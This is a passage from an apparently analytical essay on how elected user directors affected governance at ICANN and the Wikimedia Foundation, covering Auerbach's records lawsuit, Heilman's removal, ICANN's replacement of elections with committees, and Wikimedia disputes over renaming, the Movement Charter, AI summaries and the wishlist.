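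At the hearing, the judge went further, saying that if a majority could call records confidential and set its own conditions, it could always keep a minority from seeing anything. She sensed an effort to put Auerbach off for as long as possible. She gave no weight to ICANN's evidence that he had voted against the majority, since users had evidently elected him because he was a critic.

But she did not give him everything he wanted. She doubted that directors needed copies of every record, and she worried that someone might leave confidential papers on a plane or a beach.

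| Question | ICANN's letter, October 2001 | Auerbach's offer, October 2001 | Court order, July 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must he sign before seeing anything? | Yes | No | No |
| Who settles disputes over confidentiality? | The chief executive, then the audit committee, then the board | Auerbach decides, and ICANN can go to court during the notice period | The court |
| May he have copies? | On request after inspection, if ICANN agrees | Yes | Yes for non-confidential electronic records; portions of other non-confidential records on request |
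| How much notice before he discloses confidential material? | He must ask ICANN first | Seven days | At least ten days |

Both ICANN and Auerbach said they had done well in the case. In an advisory reproduced by the blog Domain Mondo, ICANN stressed that Auerbach "must respect ICANN's confidentiality designations". Byfield (2002), in the mailing-list message *ICANN updates*, quoted ICANN's view that the practical effect was much like the procedure Auerbach had rejected. Doria's later review for an ICANN working group, *Jurisdiction Subgroup ICANN Litigation Summary*, called the case "essentially a tie", though it relied on ICANN's own report of what the judge had said.

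The judge granted Auerbach's motion and denied ICANN's. Her terms were closer to the compromise Auerbach had offered than to Lynn's letter, and differed from his offer mainly in requiring three more days' notice. ICANN could have had almost the same protection nine months earlier without a lawsuit.

### What Auerbach did with the access

The judge set deadlines of 2 August for the non-confidential electronic records and 9 August for the rest. Auerbach went to ICANN's offices on 8 August 2002, twenty months after his written request and with a few months of his term left. ICANN then posted public versions of some of the papers he had inspected (ICANN, *Additional Documents Provided*, 2002). These had little or no confidential content, which makes it harder to see why ICANN had insisted on a signature before he could read them.

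No ICANN decision can be traced to what Auerbach found in the accounts that the court let him inspect. In a newspaper column published on the day of the inspection, *Internet overseer takes wrong path on accountability*, the law professor Michael Geist (2002) conceded that Auerbach might not find any "smoking guns" but criticised ICANN for obstructing its own directors. Five days later, the executive committee met to consider paying some of the costs of the committee through which governments advise ICANN. Auerbach (2002) complained in *Diary* that he could not vote on the matter because he did not belong to the executive committee.

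The lawsuit was probably more revealing than the ledger. ICANN's lawyer told the judge that no director except Davidson had ever asked to inspect the records. The judge called it "a rather sad commentary" that directors had apparently checked nothing for themselves in four years.

Auerbach's seat clearly made a difference here. Only directors have the right to inspect, so an ordinary user could not have brought this case, and the other directors had shown no interest in doing so. He passes the test of making information public, although what came out was modest. The board had already turned against public elections at the Accra meeting, four days before he sued, which weakens Domain Mondo's suggestion that ICANN later changed how it chose directors to avoid getting more like him.

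### Heilman's six months on Wikimedia's board

James Heilman, an emergency-room doctor and long-standing Wikipedia editor, joined the Wikimedia Foundation's board in 2015 after more than 1,800 editors voted for him in June. On 28 December he announced on a public mailing list that the board had removed him. The chair, Patricio Lorente, confirmed the removal within the hour but explained very little. According to The Signpost's *The crisis at New Montgomery Street* (2016), eight trustees voted to remove him, and only Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak, another trustee elected by editors, voted against it.

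The Wikimedia Foundation's bylaws allowed a majority of the board to remove any trustee at any time, "with or without cause", according to The Signpost's *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015). The newspaper asked whether the community-elected trustee's removal was related to unauthorised disclosure of information. Katherine Maher, the foundation's chief communications officer, did not answer that question, but said that to her knowledge the board had never removed a member before.

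In *Transparency*, Heilman (2016) wrote that he had found a "culture of secrecy" on the board and had argued forcefully against it, though he accepted that some matters should stay private. He said the board had not properly explained his removal even to him, although trustees repeatedly cited a lack of "mutual trust". The Signpost understood that other trustees had complained more specifically about his contact with discontented staff.

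Both accounts could be true, since conduct that Heilman saw as pressing for openness may have looked to his colleagues like a breach of trust. They had some reason to object if he was dealing with staff privately, because employees answer to the chief executive, who can't manage them well if individual trustees take up their complaints. But when a trustee doubts what the chief executive is telling the board, employees are almost the only people who can settle the doubt. A board can give staff a formal route to a committee of trustees, so that no trustee has to choose between ignoring complaints and acting alone.

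### The leaked grant papers and the chief executive's departure

Heilman later said the board had removed him partly for seeking more openness about the Knowledge Engine, a search project. The Knight Foundation, an American charity, had agreed to give the project $250,000 for a period beginning on 1 September 2015. The Wikimedia Foundation announced the grant on 6 January 2016, more than four months into that period and nine days after Heilman's removal became public. The Signpost compared his account with a page on the Knight Foundation's website and concluded that he had dated the project correctly.

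In February 2016 internal documents about the project leaked, and the foundation published the grant agreement, which described the first stage of a system for finding reliable information across the internet. That system was much more ambitious than the improvements to Wikipedia's own search that the foundation had been discussing in public. Lila Tretikov, the chief executive, announced her resignation on 25 February, about two weeks after The Signpost first reported on the documents, and left at the end of March.

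It is hard to credit Heilman with her departure, because he had lost his seat before the papers came out. Staff had been increasingly anxious for months. Relations with volunteers had been poor since 2014, when the foundation introduced "superprotect", a setting that let staff lock pages against volunteers' changes. A protest letter collected nearly 1,000 signatures and received no response, according to a timeline by White. Volunteers had also been asking about the search project before Heilman joined the board. An editor called Risker raised questions in May 2015, and The Signpost took them as a sign that even the volunteer committee reviewing the foundation's spending had not known about the project.

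Still, Heilman probably made a difference. His removal drew attention to the board just as the foundation was about to announce the grant, and his public statements gave reporters claims they could check against other documents. If he had stayed on the board, he would have remained bound by its confidentiality and might have revealed less. The disclosure itself came through leaks, a donor's website and a volunteer newspaper. The evidence supports giving him part of the credit for making the project public, and a smaller, less certain part for the change of chief executive.

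Editors elected Heilman to the board again in 2017, in an advisory vote that the board accepted. Voters could therefore overturn the board's judgement of him, but only long after the dispute had ended.

### What should stay confidential

Some of the papers Auerbach inspected contained legal advice, details of employees' pay and information that ICANN had promised by contract to protect. Publishing these could harm people who had no part in the dispute or weaken ICANN in a lawsuit. A technology organisation also has to keep unfixed security flaws private. And directors are less likely to admit doubts about a plan or a chief executive if a colleague might quote them publicly.

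ICANN's lawyer warned that a director might copy records in California and fly to Ghana or Brazil, leaving ICANN seven days to obtain a court order and then enforce it abroad. Judge Janavs thought he was exaggerating, and she read Auerbach's letter refusing to sign as accepting a duty of confidentiality. But she also said that directors sometimes breach that duty, and her order for ten days' notice guarded against that.

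These are mostly reasons to control what directors publish rather than what they read. ICANN's lawyer conceded that the dispute was about the use of documents, not access to them. The distinction also helps in judging the Knowledge Engine case. A board may have good reason to keep early negotiations with a donor private, but that reason is much weaker once the donor has agreed to pay and the work has begun.

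### Remedies and how they have worked

Inspection rights have the best record of the remedies, because Auerbach eventually obtained the documents by using them. But it took him twenty months and a lawsuit, and few volunteer directors would persist that long or find a legal organisation to represent them. A fixed deadline would help. ICANN's procedure set a 20-day deadline for providing records in ordinary cases, but it let the chief executive attach conditions first.

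An independent referee could rule on disputed documents faster than a court can hear a full case. ICANN offered to pay for a court-appointed referee, called a "special master". Janavs wanted ICANN to identify the confidential documents first, and said she would review them herself if there were few enough. An organisation could appoint such a referee in advance, so that a director would not have to sue to get one. Heilman's 2025 proposal for an elected panel on candidates' eligibility rests on the same idea.

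Access is also of limited use to a director who can't interpret the records. Auerbach was an engineer and a non-practising lawyer, so he wanted an accountant with him. ICANN's demand to approve his advisers gave management some control over who could help him check its work, although it eventually accepted the people he named. Boards usually have outside auditors as well, but a director who distrusts management may also distrust the auditors it works with. At the Accra meeting, Auerbach voted against retaining ICANN's auditors, whom he considered too close to management. He had not yet seen the ledger, so he could not test that suspicion.

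Minutes are inexpensive to publish, and ICANN already posted them. Auerbach learned from them that the executive committee had met about the $125,000 payment, but not why ICANN needed the consultant. Minutes also appear after the decision, while publishing the board's papers beforehand gives users time to respond. A single director can sometimes do this. During the Accra meeting, Auerbach posted the proposed resolutions on his own website, which he believed was the only place where the public outside Accra could read them while the board was still discussing them.

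He also published how he voted on each resolution and why. His notes gave voters more to judge him by than a tally would have, and they record some small successes. When the board considered a grace period for people who had let a domain name expire, he asked why the resolution left the details to staff. The discussion ended with a general view that staff should work closely with the policy body responsible for domain names, though he doubted they would. Wikimedia's resolution on Heilman, by contrast, named the trustees on each side but gave no reasons, so Jemielniak's supporters could see that he had dissented but not what he objected to.

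All of these remedies depend on the director keeping the seat. Auerbach's lawyer told the court that Auerbach's inspection rights would probably end with his term, which is why Janavs set such short deadlines. If a board can remove a director without cause, as Wikimedia's could, it can end a dispute over records by removing the person who asked for them. Requiring a stated reason or a vote of the electorate would make that harder, but would also make it harder to remove a director who had leaked private information.

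## How ICANN replaced elected user directors with committees

By the time Karl Auerbach won his lawsuit, ICANN was already abolishing his seat. The board had turned against public elections at its March 2002 meeting in Accra, and new bylaws took effect that December. Internet users have not voted directly for an ICANN director since, and twenty people now choose one director on their behalf.

### Half the board or a third

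ICANN's original plan reserved nine of its nineteen board seats for At-Large directors but left open how to choose them. Users elected five in 2000. Members of ICANN's initial board, whom the law professor Michael Froomkin called "squatters", kept the other four seats. In January 2001 the board set up a committee to study what should happen next. Its chair was Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, and its members included Esther Dyson, who had chaired ICANN's first board.

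The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, the independent review of the 2000 election, published its proposal first, in August 2001. It proposed that users directly elect nine directors, as many as the technical and business groups together chose. Each of the five regions would elect one director, and members worldwide would elect the other four, with no region taking more than one of those four seats. Anyone could become a member by registering online and answering a letter.

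The NGO and Academic ICANN Study put the cost of the 2000 election at about $350,000. It calculated that even a membership programme costing $1 million would come to less than four cents for each .com domain name.

Bildt's At-Large Study Committee published its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* in November 2001. The report also recommended direct elections, but for six seats and with a narrower electorate of individuals who held a domain name and paid a fee. The committee thought that buying a domain name would help to confirm a voter's identity, and that the fee would make the system pay for itself. It had found no way to run an election based on email addresses "with even moderate confidence" that it had prevented fraud or capture.

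The independent reviewers had already rejected limiting the vote to domain-name holders. Many users affected by ICANN's decisions owned no domain name, and someone could still pack the voter roll by registering many names. VeriSign estimated that more than 80% of registrants in the main international domains were commercial. The committee replied that most holders were individuals or firms with fewer than ten employees. Both claims could be true, since a one-person business is commercial. But such a business may want different things from ICANN than someone who only reads websites.

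The committee chose six seats because it saw ICANN as a balance among developers, providers and users, each with about a third of the board. Hans Klein, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, objected at a public meeting that month. According to Harvard's *ICANN At Large Study Committee* (2001), a set of notes on the meeting, he argued that developers and providers often overlapped, so a board split nine to nine would become one split six to twelve. (The chief executive held the nineteenth seat.)

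The difference between nine user directors and six mattered most for bylaw amendments, which needed two-thirds of the board, or thirteen of nineteen votes. Seven directors could block an amendment, so nine user directors would have had two votes to spare, while six would have been one short. The committee recognized that other directors might abolish the user seats, and recommended requiring a supermajority for later changes to ICANN's governance. Its six directors could have blocked those changes under a three-quarters rule, which would have required fifteen votes, but not under a two-thirds rule.

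The committee based its plan on more than 1,163 forum comments and sixteen public events, but still had trouble interesting people in the subject. It concluded that the wider internet community would tacitly approve any arrangement that kept the internet stable. This inference is weak, because people who have never heard of a plan can't be assumed to approve of it. ICANN's *At Large Study Committee Report* (2001), a board resolution of 15 November, set the Accra meeting as the deadline for the board's decision.

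### Stuart Lynn's case against elections

About two weeks before that meeting, Stuart Lynn, the chief executive who had refused Auerbach's terms for inspecting the accounts, published ICANN's *President's Report* (2002). He argued that ICANN was failing because the organisations it most needed would not take part. Most of the 243 registries for country domains, such as .de and .jp, had no agreement with ICANN, and neither did most operators of the root servers, the computers at the top of the domain name system. Lynn blamed three years of argument about representation for much of the trouble and called At-Large membership the "single largest distraction".

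Lynn also thought the elections were "fatally flawed". The world had no electoral roll and no consistent way to verify people's identities, so a self-selected group of strangers would choose the directors. Their reasons for voting might have nothing to do with keeping the domain name system stable. He wrote that if Bildt's respected committee had failed to produce a consensus, one probably did not exist.

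Voters were indeed hard to verify, as the 2000 election had shown. The argument that operators were missing from ICANN is weaker, since ending user elections would not necessarily persuade a country registry that distrusted ICANN to sign a contract. Lynn connected the two problems by arguing that ICANN had little money and few staff, and that governments could both press the registries to cooperate and represent the public better than "a few thousands of self-selected voters".

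He proposed a fifteen-member board. Governments would nominate five members and a nominating committee another five, and the sitting board would have to confirm all ten. The nominating committee's seven voting members would all be sitting directors or people the board had appointed. The chief executive and the heads of four technical and policy bodies would hold the remaining five seats.

The independent reviewers had considered similar ideas the previous summer. They opposed government appointees because ICANN existed partly as an alternative to intergovernmental control, and governments already advised it through a committee. They also warned that indirect elections would make ICANN easier to capture, because a group would have to win over far fewer people.

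Dyson disagreed with Lynn's plan too, although in *ICANN Chief Calls For Overhaul* she urged people to offer constructive criticism of what was still only a proposal. Lynn had proposed that governments represent the public in place of elected directors. On 31 May 2002 a board committee dropped the government seats, according to Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal*, but did not bring back the elections.

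| Plan | Voting directors | Seats users would fill | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's original plan | 19 | 9 | Left open |
| NGO and Academic ICANN Study, August 2001 | 19 | 9 | Direct election, with membership open to anyone |
| At-Large Study Committee, November 2001 | 19 | 6 | Direct election by individual domain name holders |
| Lynn, February 2002 | 15 | 0 | Governments and a nominating committee propose ten directors |
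| Bylaws of December 2002 | 15 | 0 | A Nominating Committee picks eight directors |

In 2002 the five elected directors could not have stopped the change even if they had all voted against it, because the other fourteen had one more vote than they needed to pass it. The new bylaws kept the At-Large directors on a "transition board" until ICANN chose a new board under the reformed procedures.

### Did the experiment fail?

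Klein thought ICANN had given up on elections too early. In *The feasibility of global democracy* (2001), he concluded that the elections had worked well enough to justify spending money on improving them, and that they cast doubt on strong claims that global democracy is impossible.

John Palfrey, who directed an internet research centre at Harvard Law School, called ICANN a "semidemocracy" in *The End of the Experiment* (2004), meaning that a governing group allows some participation but keeps control. Supporters could see five elected directors out of nineteen as a first step towards a fully elected board, while critics could see a way to placate users without giving them power. Palfrey thought the mixture was unsustainable in either case, and that ICANN should become truly representative or concentrate on its technical work.

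Palfrey favoured the second course. He thought ICANN's work was too technical to interest most users, and that companies that ran search engines or filtered web traffic affected them more directly. But he did not think ICANN's failure showed that online elections or global democratic institutions could never succeed.

His team also tested whether ICANN's board listened to users between elections. They collected about 100,000 messages posted to ICANN's public mailing lists and comment forums from late 1998 to July 2003, and compared the opinions in them with the board's decisions on four subjects. They read every comment on issues that drew fewer than 400, and a random sample of the comments on other issues.

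The board's decisions followed the advice of its technical reviewers and specialist bodies more closely than the public comments. For example, it chose the only .biz applicant that had received more negative comments than positive ones. On 23 August 2002 it approved VeriSign's plan to sell places in a queue for domain names that might expire, although commenters had overwhelmingly opposed the plan, as had the council that advised the board on domain name policy. Commenters were just as hostile to Lynn's reforms.

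People who post on such forums are no more typical of internet users than the people who voted in 2000. Andrew McLaughlin, ICANN's former policy chief, published a rebuttal, and Palfrey conceded that the forums were among the least important ways to take part. The study does show that five elected directors did not make the board follow its most vocal users, since the board approved the VeriSign plan while those directors were still in office.

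Within three years of the change, *What to Do About ICANN* (Klein and Mueller, 2005) proposed restoring the elections and creating an international body to replace American oversight. In an article for CircleID, Mueller expected some readers to roll their eyes, but he wrote that experience with the committee that had replaced the elected directors made the 2000 elections look better.

In *ICANN Reform*, Klein (2005) argued that powerful players could capture a private regulator like ICANN, and called for legal limits on everyone involved, including governments, rather than relying on elections alone. Such limits would have helped in 2002, when a majority of the board could remove the elected seats without asking the voters who had filled them.

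### From a local group to Seat 15

ICANN replaced direct elections with a structure that has several layers. The lowest layer consists of more than 200 At-Large Structures, which are local groups such as computer clubs, consumer associations and chapters of the Internet Society. These groups belong to five regional organisations, which also admit individuals. Justine Chew, the current At-Large director, joined the Asia-Pacific organisation as an individual in 2017.

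Each regional organisation chooses two members of the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which advises the board on behalf of users. ICANN's Nominating Committee appoints the other five. The regions do not always hold a vote. ICANN's *2026 ALAC and RALO Elections, Selections and Appointments Workspace* (2026) set aside five days in May for elections "if required".

| Layer | Size | Who chooses |
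|---|---|---|
| Local groups | More than 200 | Their own members |
| Regional organisations | 5 | Local groups and individual members choose the leaders |
| ALAC | 15 members | Regional organisations choose 10, the Nominating Committee 5 |
| At-Large director (Seat 15) | 1 of 16 voting directors | The 15 ALAC members and 5 regional chairs |

From 2003 to 2010, the At-Large Advisory Committee could send only a non-voting liaison to the board. Sébastien Bachollet became the first voting director chosen through At-Large in December 2010, eight years after the bylaws ended direct elections.

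Eleven of the twenty electors make a majority, whereas 34,035 people voted in 2000. The Nominating Committee appoints five of the twenty electors and also fills eight of the other seats on the board. ALAC in turn sends five voting members to the Nominating Committee. This may give At-Large more say over the board's membership than its own single seat does, but this influence is even further removed from an ordinary user's vote.

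The Nominating Committee can bring in people who might never win a popular election. It had 106 applicants in 2025, according to internetnews.me (2025). One of its three choices for the board that year was Raúl Echeberría, who had lost the election for the Latin American seat in 2000.

Candidates for the At-Large director's seat now go through extensive vetting before the electors vote. In the latest selection, an evaluation committee met fifteen times, scored the applicants and interviewed each of them for 45 minutes. The regional organisations could add names to the committee's list. Four candidates reached the vote in February 2026, and ICANN gave the At-Large community chances to question them in writing and in a live session.

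All four candidates had long experience of ICANN. Bachollet and Rafael Ibarra had both been directors, and Maureen Hilyard had chaired ALAC. Chew, who won, was a vice-chair of ALAC and had worked on ICANN's rules for new domain endings for more than a decade. The twenty electors could judge this experience much better than most voters could have in 2000. But they are also unlikely to choose someone like Auerbach, an outsider who wanted to dismiss the management and was elected by North American users.

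A week after the vote, the Empowered Community Administration (2026) designated Chew for a three-year term. She took her seat in October, replacing León Felipe Sánchez Ambía. Her move left an ALAC seat vacant with a year left in its term, and ICANN's *2026 Special Election for APRALO-selected ALAC Member* (2026) gave the Asia-Pacific organisation ten working days to nominate successors.

### What happened to ALAC's advice

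The board does not have to follow ALAC's advice, and when it decides as ALAC wanted, other groups have often pressed for the same decision. The most prominent example is the fight over .org, the domain many charities and campaign groups use.

ICANN gave .org to the Internet Society in October 2002. The few public comments favoured another bidder, and Palfrey thought a consultant's technical review had probably influenced the decision most. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the company that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. Nonprofits feared higher prices and pressure to censor their sites, and campaigned against the sale for months.

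ALAC took a more moderate position, advising ICANN in January 2020 to attach conditions to the sale of .org that would protect the domain's nonprofit users. Its role was awkward because many of its local groups were chapters of the Internet Society, the seller.

On 30 April 2020 ICANN's board refused to approve the sale. It objected to replacing a nonprofit owner with a commercial one and to the $360 million of debt. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general, whose office supervises charities in the state where ICANN is incorporated, had urged the board to refuse. The board went further than the conditions ALAC had asked for, and the attorney general had legal powers that ALAC lacked. At-Large may have helped persuade the board that the sale endangered the public interest, but the outcome can't be credited to At-Large.

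ALAC had less success with new domain endings in regulated fields such as health and finance, where a misleading website could do serious harm. In October 2014 it asked the board to halt work on these endings until ICANN had stronger consumer safeguards, but the board did not. ICANN had already adopted some safeguards in response to demands that governments had been making since April 2013, so the protections users did get owed more to governments than to ALAC.

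Neither case meets the test of a changed decision. At-Large members may have had more influence in the working groups that draft policy, where Chew did much of her work before joining the board. A change made at that stage might never appear as a disagreement between ALAC and the board. But engineers, companies and officials in those groups may also have influenced the drafts, so it is very hard to tell whose argument prevailed.

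### Does At-Large reach ordinary users?

ICANN's bylaws require periodic reviews of its constituent bodies, and a group of directors oversees these reviews, according to ICANN's *Organizational Effectiveness Committee of the Board (OEC)*. In 2017 the consultancy ITEMS International completed a review of At-Large based on interviews, an online survey and At-Large's documents. It concluded that At-Large had a legitimate role but struggled to involve ordinary users. It also found that the same few people rotated through the leading posts and that many local groups took little part in policy work.

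The reviewers heard mostly from people who already knew ICANN, so their evidence is better on how At-Large worked than on what the wider public wanted from it. The evidence is still damaging to At-Large, because people inside ICANN were the most likely to have noticed if local groups were regularly passing on their members' views.

ITEMS recommended an "Empowered Membership Model," in which individuals would join At-Large directly and work on policy without going through a local group. At-Large agreed that it needed more active participants but rejected the model, arguing that the reviewers had misunderstood parts of its structure and that its regions were already opening up to individuals. In 2018 the board accepted At-Large's own plan for improvements instead.

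The reply had some basis, as Chew's route into the Asia-Pacific organisation shows. But it left the existing leaders in charge of reforming a system that the reviewers thought those leaders dominated. A user who joins a regional organisation today can help choose two members of ALAC, who cast two of the twenty votes that elect one of ICANN's sixteen voting directors.

About ten years after ICANN's founding, Mueller wrote in a paper, with Klein and others concurring, that ICANN typically responded to concerns about its accountability by creating more opportunities for public comment and review. At-Large gives users many such opportunities, and those who use them can become experts in ICANN's work. But they cannot vote directly to remove a director who ignores them. ALAC would have to act for them through the Empowered Community.

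## Which decisions changed at the Wikimedia Foundation

In the Wikimedia Foundation's best-documented disputes since 2020, the effects of petitions and protests are much easier to trace than those of elected trustees. This is so even though Wikimedia's editors still help to fill half the board's seats, which should have more effect than the single At-Large seat at ICANN, where users lost their direct vote.

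### The plan to rename the foundation after Wikipedia

In 2020 the board wanted more people to recognise its brand and had told staff to have new names ready for Wikipedia's twentieth birthday in 2021. On 16 June the foundation presented three options: Wikipedia Foundation, Wikipedia Organization and Wikipedia Network Trust. By the end of the month, opponents outnumbered supporters by about ten to one in one discussion among editors, according to The Signpost (2020). Editors also agreed unanimously in a straw poll that any survey about names should offer the existing one as prominently as the new ones.

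By then, more than 330 people and 34 affiliates had signed a letter calling for an immediate pause. They argued that clear distinctions between the foundation, the affiliates and individual contributors were essential, and that changing them required the communities' informed consent (The Signpost, *Open letter on renaming*, 2020).

On 24 September the board paused the work until at least March 2021. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* (2020) lists nine trustees in favour, none against and one absent. Elected trustees such as Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak supported the pause, and so did Jimmy Wales and appointed trustees such as Raju Narisetti. The board put Heilman, Narisetti and Shani Evenstein Sigalov on a committee to plan how any future discussion of names should work, and told them to recruit at least one person who had signed the letter. Evenstein Sigalov advertised for advisers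 on the letter's discussion page, *Talk:Community open letter on renaming*, and hoped for a decision by July 2021, but the foundation still has the same name.

This counts as a changed decision because the board's earlier instruction to staff is on record and the outcome was different. But the board acted on a staff recommendation, after briefings on the staff's surveys and the open letter. It also cited the pandemic, which could explain a delay but not why the old name has lasted six more years. Elected trustees voted for the pause alongside appointed trustees, and two of them helped plan the next steps. Nothing the elected trustees did before September is on record, so most of the traceable credit goes to the letter's signers and the staff who recommended stopping.

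### How the board refused the Movement Charter

A committee spent several years drafting a Movement Charter to settle which powers belong to the foundation and which belong to volunteers and their organisations. The charter would have created a Global Council to help distribute money, develop technology and support affiliates. The foundation then had about $250 million in assets and $180 million in yearly revenue, according to Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe (2024), in *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter; Wikimedia Foundation opposes ratification*.

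Editors and affiliates voted on the draft Charter from 25 June to 9 July 2024, and both groups approved it. The affiliates' vote was 93 to 18, with the rest neutral. The Charter also needed the board's approval, but the board rejected it on 8 July, a day before the other voting closed.

The board's chair gave the reasons three days later in Tymkiv (2024), *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*. She wrote that the internet had changed since planning began in 2018, with new regulation, changes in search and the rise of generative AI, and that the movement's money was growing more slowly. The board accepted that people needed clearer roles, but wanted to clarify them through limited trials instead of adopting the whole Charter. It approved three experiments, one for each of the proposed council's areas of work.

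A single resolution contained both the experiments and the refusal of the Charter. Mike Peel, a trustee from the community and affiliate process, supported the Charter and the experiments, so he could not support both with one vote. He proposed separate votes and Victoria Doronina seconded him, but the motion failed, according to the minutes quoted in Wikimedia-l's *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter* (2024). Evenstein Sigalov then proposed the original resolution, Kathy Collins seconded it, and it passed.

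Elected trustees were therefore on both sides. Doronina wanted separate votes but opposed the Charter, which she called "a power grab by the affiliates". She thought the Global Council would waste resources, and objected that the vote's quorum was only 2% of eligible editors. Bri and colleagues quoted these remarks in an article partly written by Lane Rasberry, who was about to stand against her for the board. After readers complained that the article took her comments out of context, other editors removed one sentence and rewrote another.

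Turnout was low even by Wikimedia's standards. About 2,450 individuals voted on the Charter, compared with nearly 6,000 in the trustee election that September. If about as many editors were eligible as in 2022, under 4% of them voted on the Charter.

Like the board, Wikimedia Australia, an affiliate, had doubts about the Charter. It found the proposed model bureaucratic and unclear about how the Global Council would share responsibility with the foundation's trustees, and it cast a blank vote.

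Doronina and Lorenzo Losa, both publicly associated with the refusal, won re-election in September. *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) quotes a mailing-list post noting that many people had predicted a backlash. Their re-election is weak evidence that most editors agreed with the refusal, because with four seats to fill, a candidate needed only about a fifth of the votes, and voters may have cared more about other subjects.

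Elected trustees took part in this decision, but there is no sign that their seats altered it. Peel failed to change the procedure or the outcome. The board did agree to record dissenting trustees' views in the minutes, so editors could see his position and what he had tried to do, which they could not learn from the ten names listed under the 2020 bylaws.

### The councils set up instead

Two of the three experiments became councils. The Product and Technology Advisory Council started in October 2024 as a one-year pilot. It was planned to have eight volunteers, five of them technical contributors and three from Wikipedia, alongside foundation staff. Its members include Selena Deckelmann, the chief product and technology officer, whose department the council advises. The volunteers were appointed rather than elected by editors.

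An update from the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) describes the council's early work. The council chose mobile editing as a priority and made further recommendations on it in May 2025. In July, after a dispute over AI on English Wikipedia, the council formed two working groups, one on how the foundation should announce new features and one on how it should run experiments. This advice could be useful, but the update does not identify a product the foundation changed because of it.

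The Global Resource Distribution Council, which began a two-year pilot in August 2025, has more authority. It can make policy for the foundation's main community grants fund, oversee the regional committees that award money, and create new committees. But it only advises on the size and division of the overall grants budget, which the foundation still controls.

These councils are the elected trustees' best claim to a positive result in the Charter dispute, since Peel supported the experiments and the whole board adopted them. But there is no record of who first suggested them. An elected trustee may have proposed them as a compromise, or staff may have drafted them to make the refusal easier to accept.

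### Machine-written summaries

The AI dispute that occupied the product council began with a plan to put machine-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. The foundation explained in MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries* that it hoped the summaries would make long, difficult articles easier to read.

Staff had already run a small test from 4 to 17 December 2024 among readers who had installed a browser extension. The summaries appeared more than 10,000 times, and readers opened them 825 times, or about 8% of the time. Staff also asked readers whether the summary was useful, and about 75 of the 101 responses were "yes". Editors who later checked the summaries found inaccuracies and promotional wording.

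On 2 June 2025 the foundation's web team announced a two-week trial of AI-generated article summaries on Wikipedia's mobile site. Editors found mistakes in the sample summary of the dopamine article, and many rejected the whole idea. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* begged the foundation not to copy Google and predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". According to The Desk's *Wikipedia pauses test of AI-generated article summaries* (2025), editors also feared that their own contributions would lose value.

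Soni, Robertsky and colleagues (2025) reported in *Happy 7 millionth!* that the team put the project on hold after eleven days of discussion. A project manager conceded that the foundation should have introduced the idea better when first raising it with editors in March.

This is the clearest example of a changed decision, since staff had announced their plan and stopped after editors objected. No trustee appears in these accounts, and a two-week experiment by one team would not normally need a board vote.

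It is less clear that editors were speaking for readers. The 75 favourable answers came from people curious enough to install an extension and open a summary, so they are weak evidence of what the public wanted. They still suggest that some readers wanted a feature that editors refused on their behalf. Editors had good reason to worry about errors, and readers answering a yes-or-no question might not have noticed any.

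The trial also came up in that autumn's trustee election. In his campaign video, Rasberry said the foundation was proposing to replace some human-written text with AI text. Commenters on the report by Kolbe and colleagues disagreed about whether this was fair, since the summaries would have appeared above the articles and nothing would have been deleted. The board removed Rasberry from the ballot, so editors never voted on his position.

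### The wishlist and the strike pledge

Editors were less successful in 2026, when the foundation disbanded a team of programmers they valued. The Community Tech team built features that editors requested through an annual survey, the Community Wishlist. The foundation had started the survey in 2015, after angering editors by imposing several features, including a full-screen image viewer. Administrators of the German and English Wikipedias could edit their sites' code to keep the viewer away from readers, and the foundation had created a restriction called "superprotect" to stop them.

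For several years the team worked through the ten most popular requests. The results include a tool that repairs dead links and another that spots copyright violations. But large projects used up its time, and in 2021 it stopped promising to take on the top ten.

In 2024 the foundation replaced votes on individual requests with votes on broad "focus areas", over the objections of many volunteers. The survey had attracted 1,439 editors in 2023. Only 439 took part in the new system, according to *Community Tech team is disbanded, controversy erupts* (Mitchsavl, Datta and HaeB, 2026). In August 2025 the foundation said it would bring back votes on individual requests. The drop in participation may have done more to discredit the new system than the editors' original complaints.

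On 20 May 2026 the foundation announced that it was disbanding the team of six and spreading its work among other teams. Mitchsavl and colleagues report that managers had decided this the previous September without consulting the community. If so, they apparently did not consult the product council either. Sohom Datta, who co-wrote the article, was among that council's first volunteer members.

Some of the team had helped form a staff union, and editors suspected retaliation, which the foundation denied. The union said it did not know the motive. More than 1,000 editors, including 55 of English Wikipedia's 817 administrators, said they were willing to join collective action, such as an editing strike, if the union called for it.

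The foundation did not reinstate the team. Three of the six employees found other jobs there and three left. Deckelmann did agree to drop the wishlist's focus areas and return to an annual survey. Only 30 people supported the request for those changes, but it came during a much larger protest. Again, no account of the dispute describes an elected trustee intervening, although trustees may have spoken to managers privately.

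### Do elected trustees come to think like the board?

Evenstein Sigalov, an elected trustee, proposed the resolution refusing the Charter, and Losa, also elected, was one of the refusal's best-known defenders. Both sat on the committee that recommended removing the two candidates in 2025. Critics could conclude that elected trustees gradually adopt the board's outlook once they have its legal duties and read the same papers as the other members.

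Training for candidates may encourage this. Losa and Maciej Nadzikiewicz told Soni that all the 2024 candidates, including themselves, had attended a full-day workshop and several online sessions on strategy and trustees' responsibilities.

Peel is the best counterexample, since he still supported the Charter after serving on the board. Doronina's case also fits poorly, because her main complaint was that affiliates would gain power, and an ordinary editor could have that worry without reading a board paper. Showing that the board changed her mind would require knowing what she thought before she joined. Voters may have chosen someone who already distrusted large new committees.

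After the removals in 2025, former trustee Christophe Henner said the foundation and the communities were "two centers of power" in the movement and did not share that power. Heilman, another former trustee, was just as critical when he called for an independent eligibility panel. Serving on the board had not made either man content with how it was run. Their openness after leaving suggests that a seat sometimes limits what trustees say more than it changes what they believe, although former trustees who agreed with the board had less reason to speak up.

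### Do they improve proposals in private?

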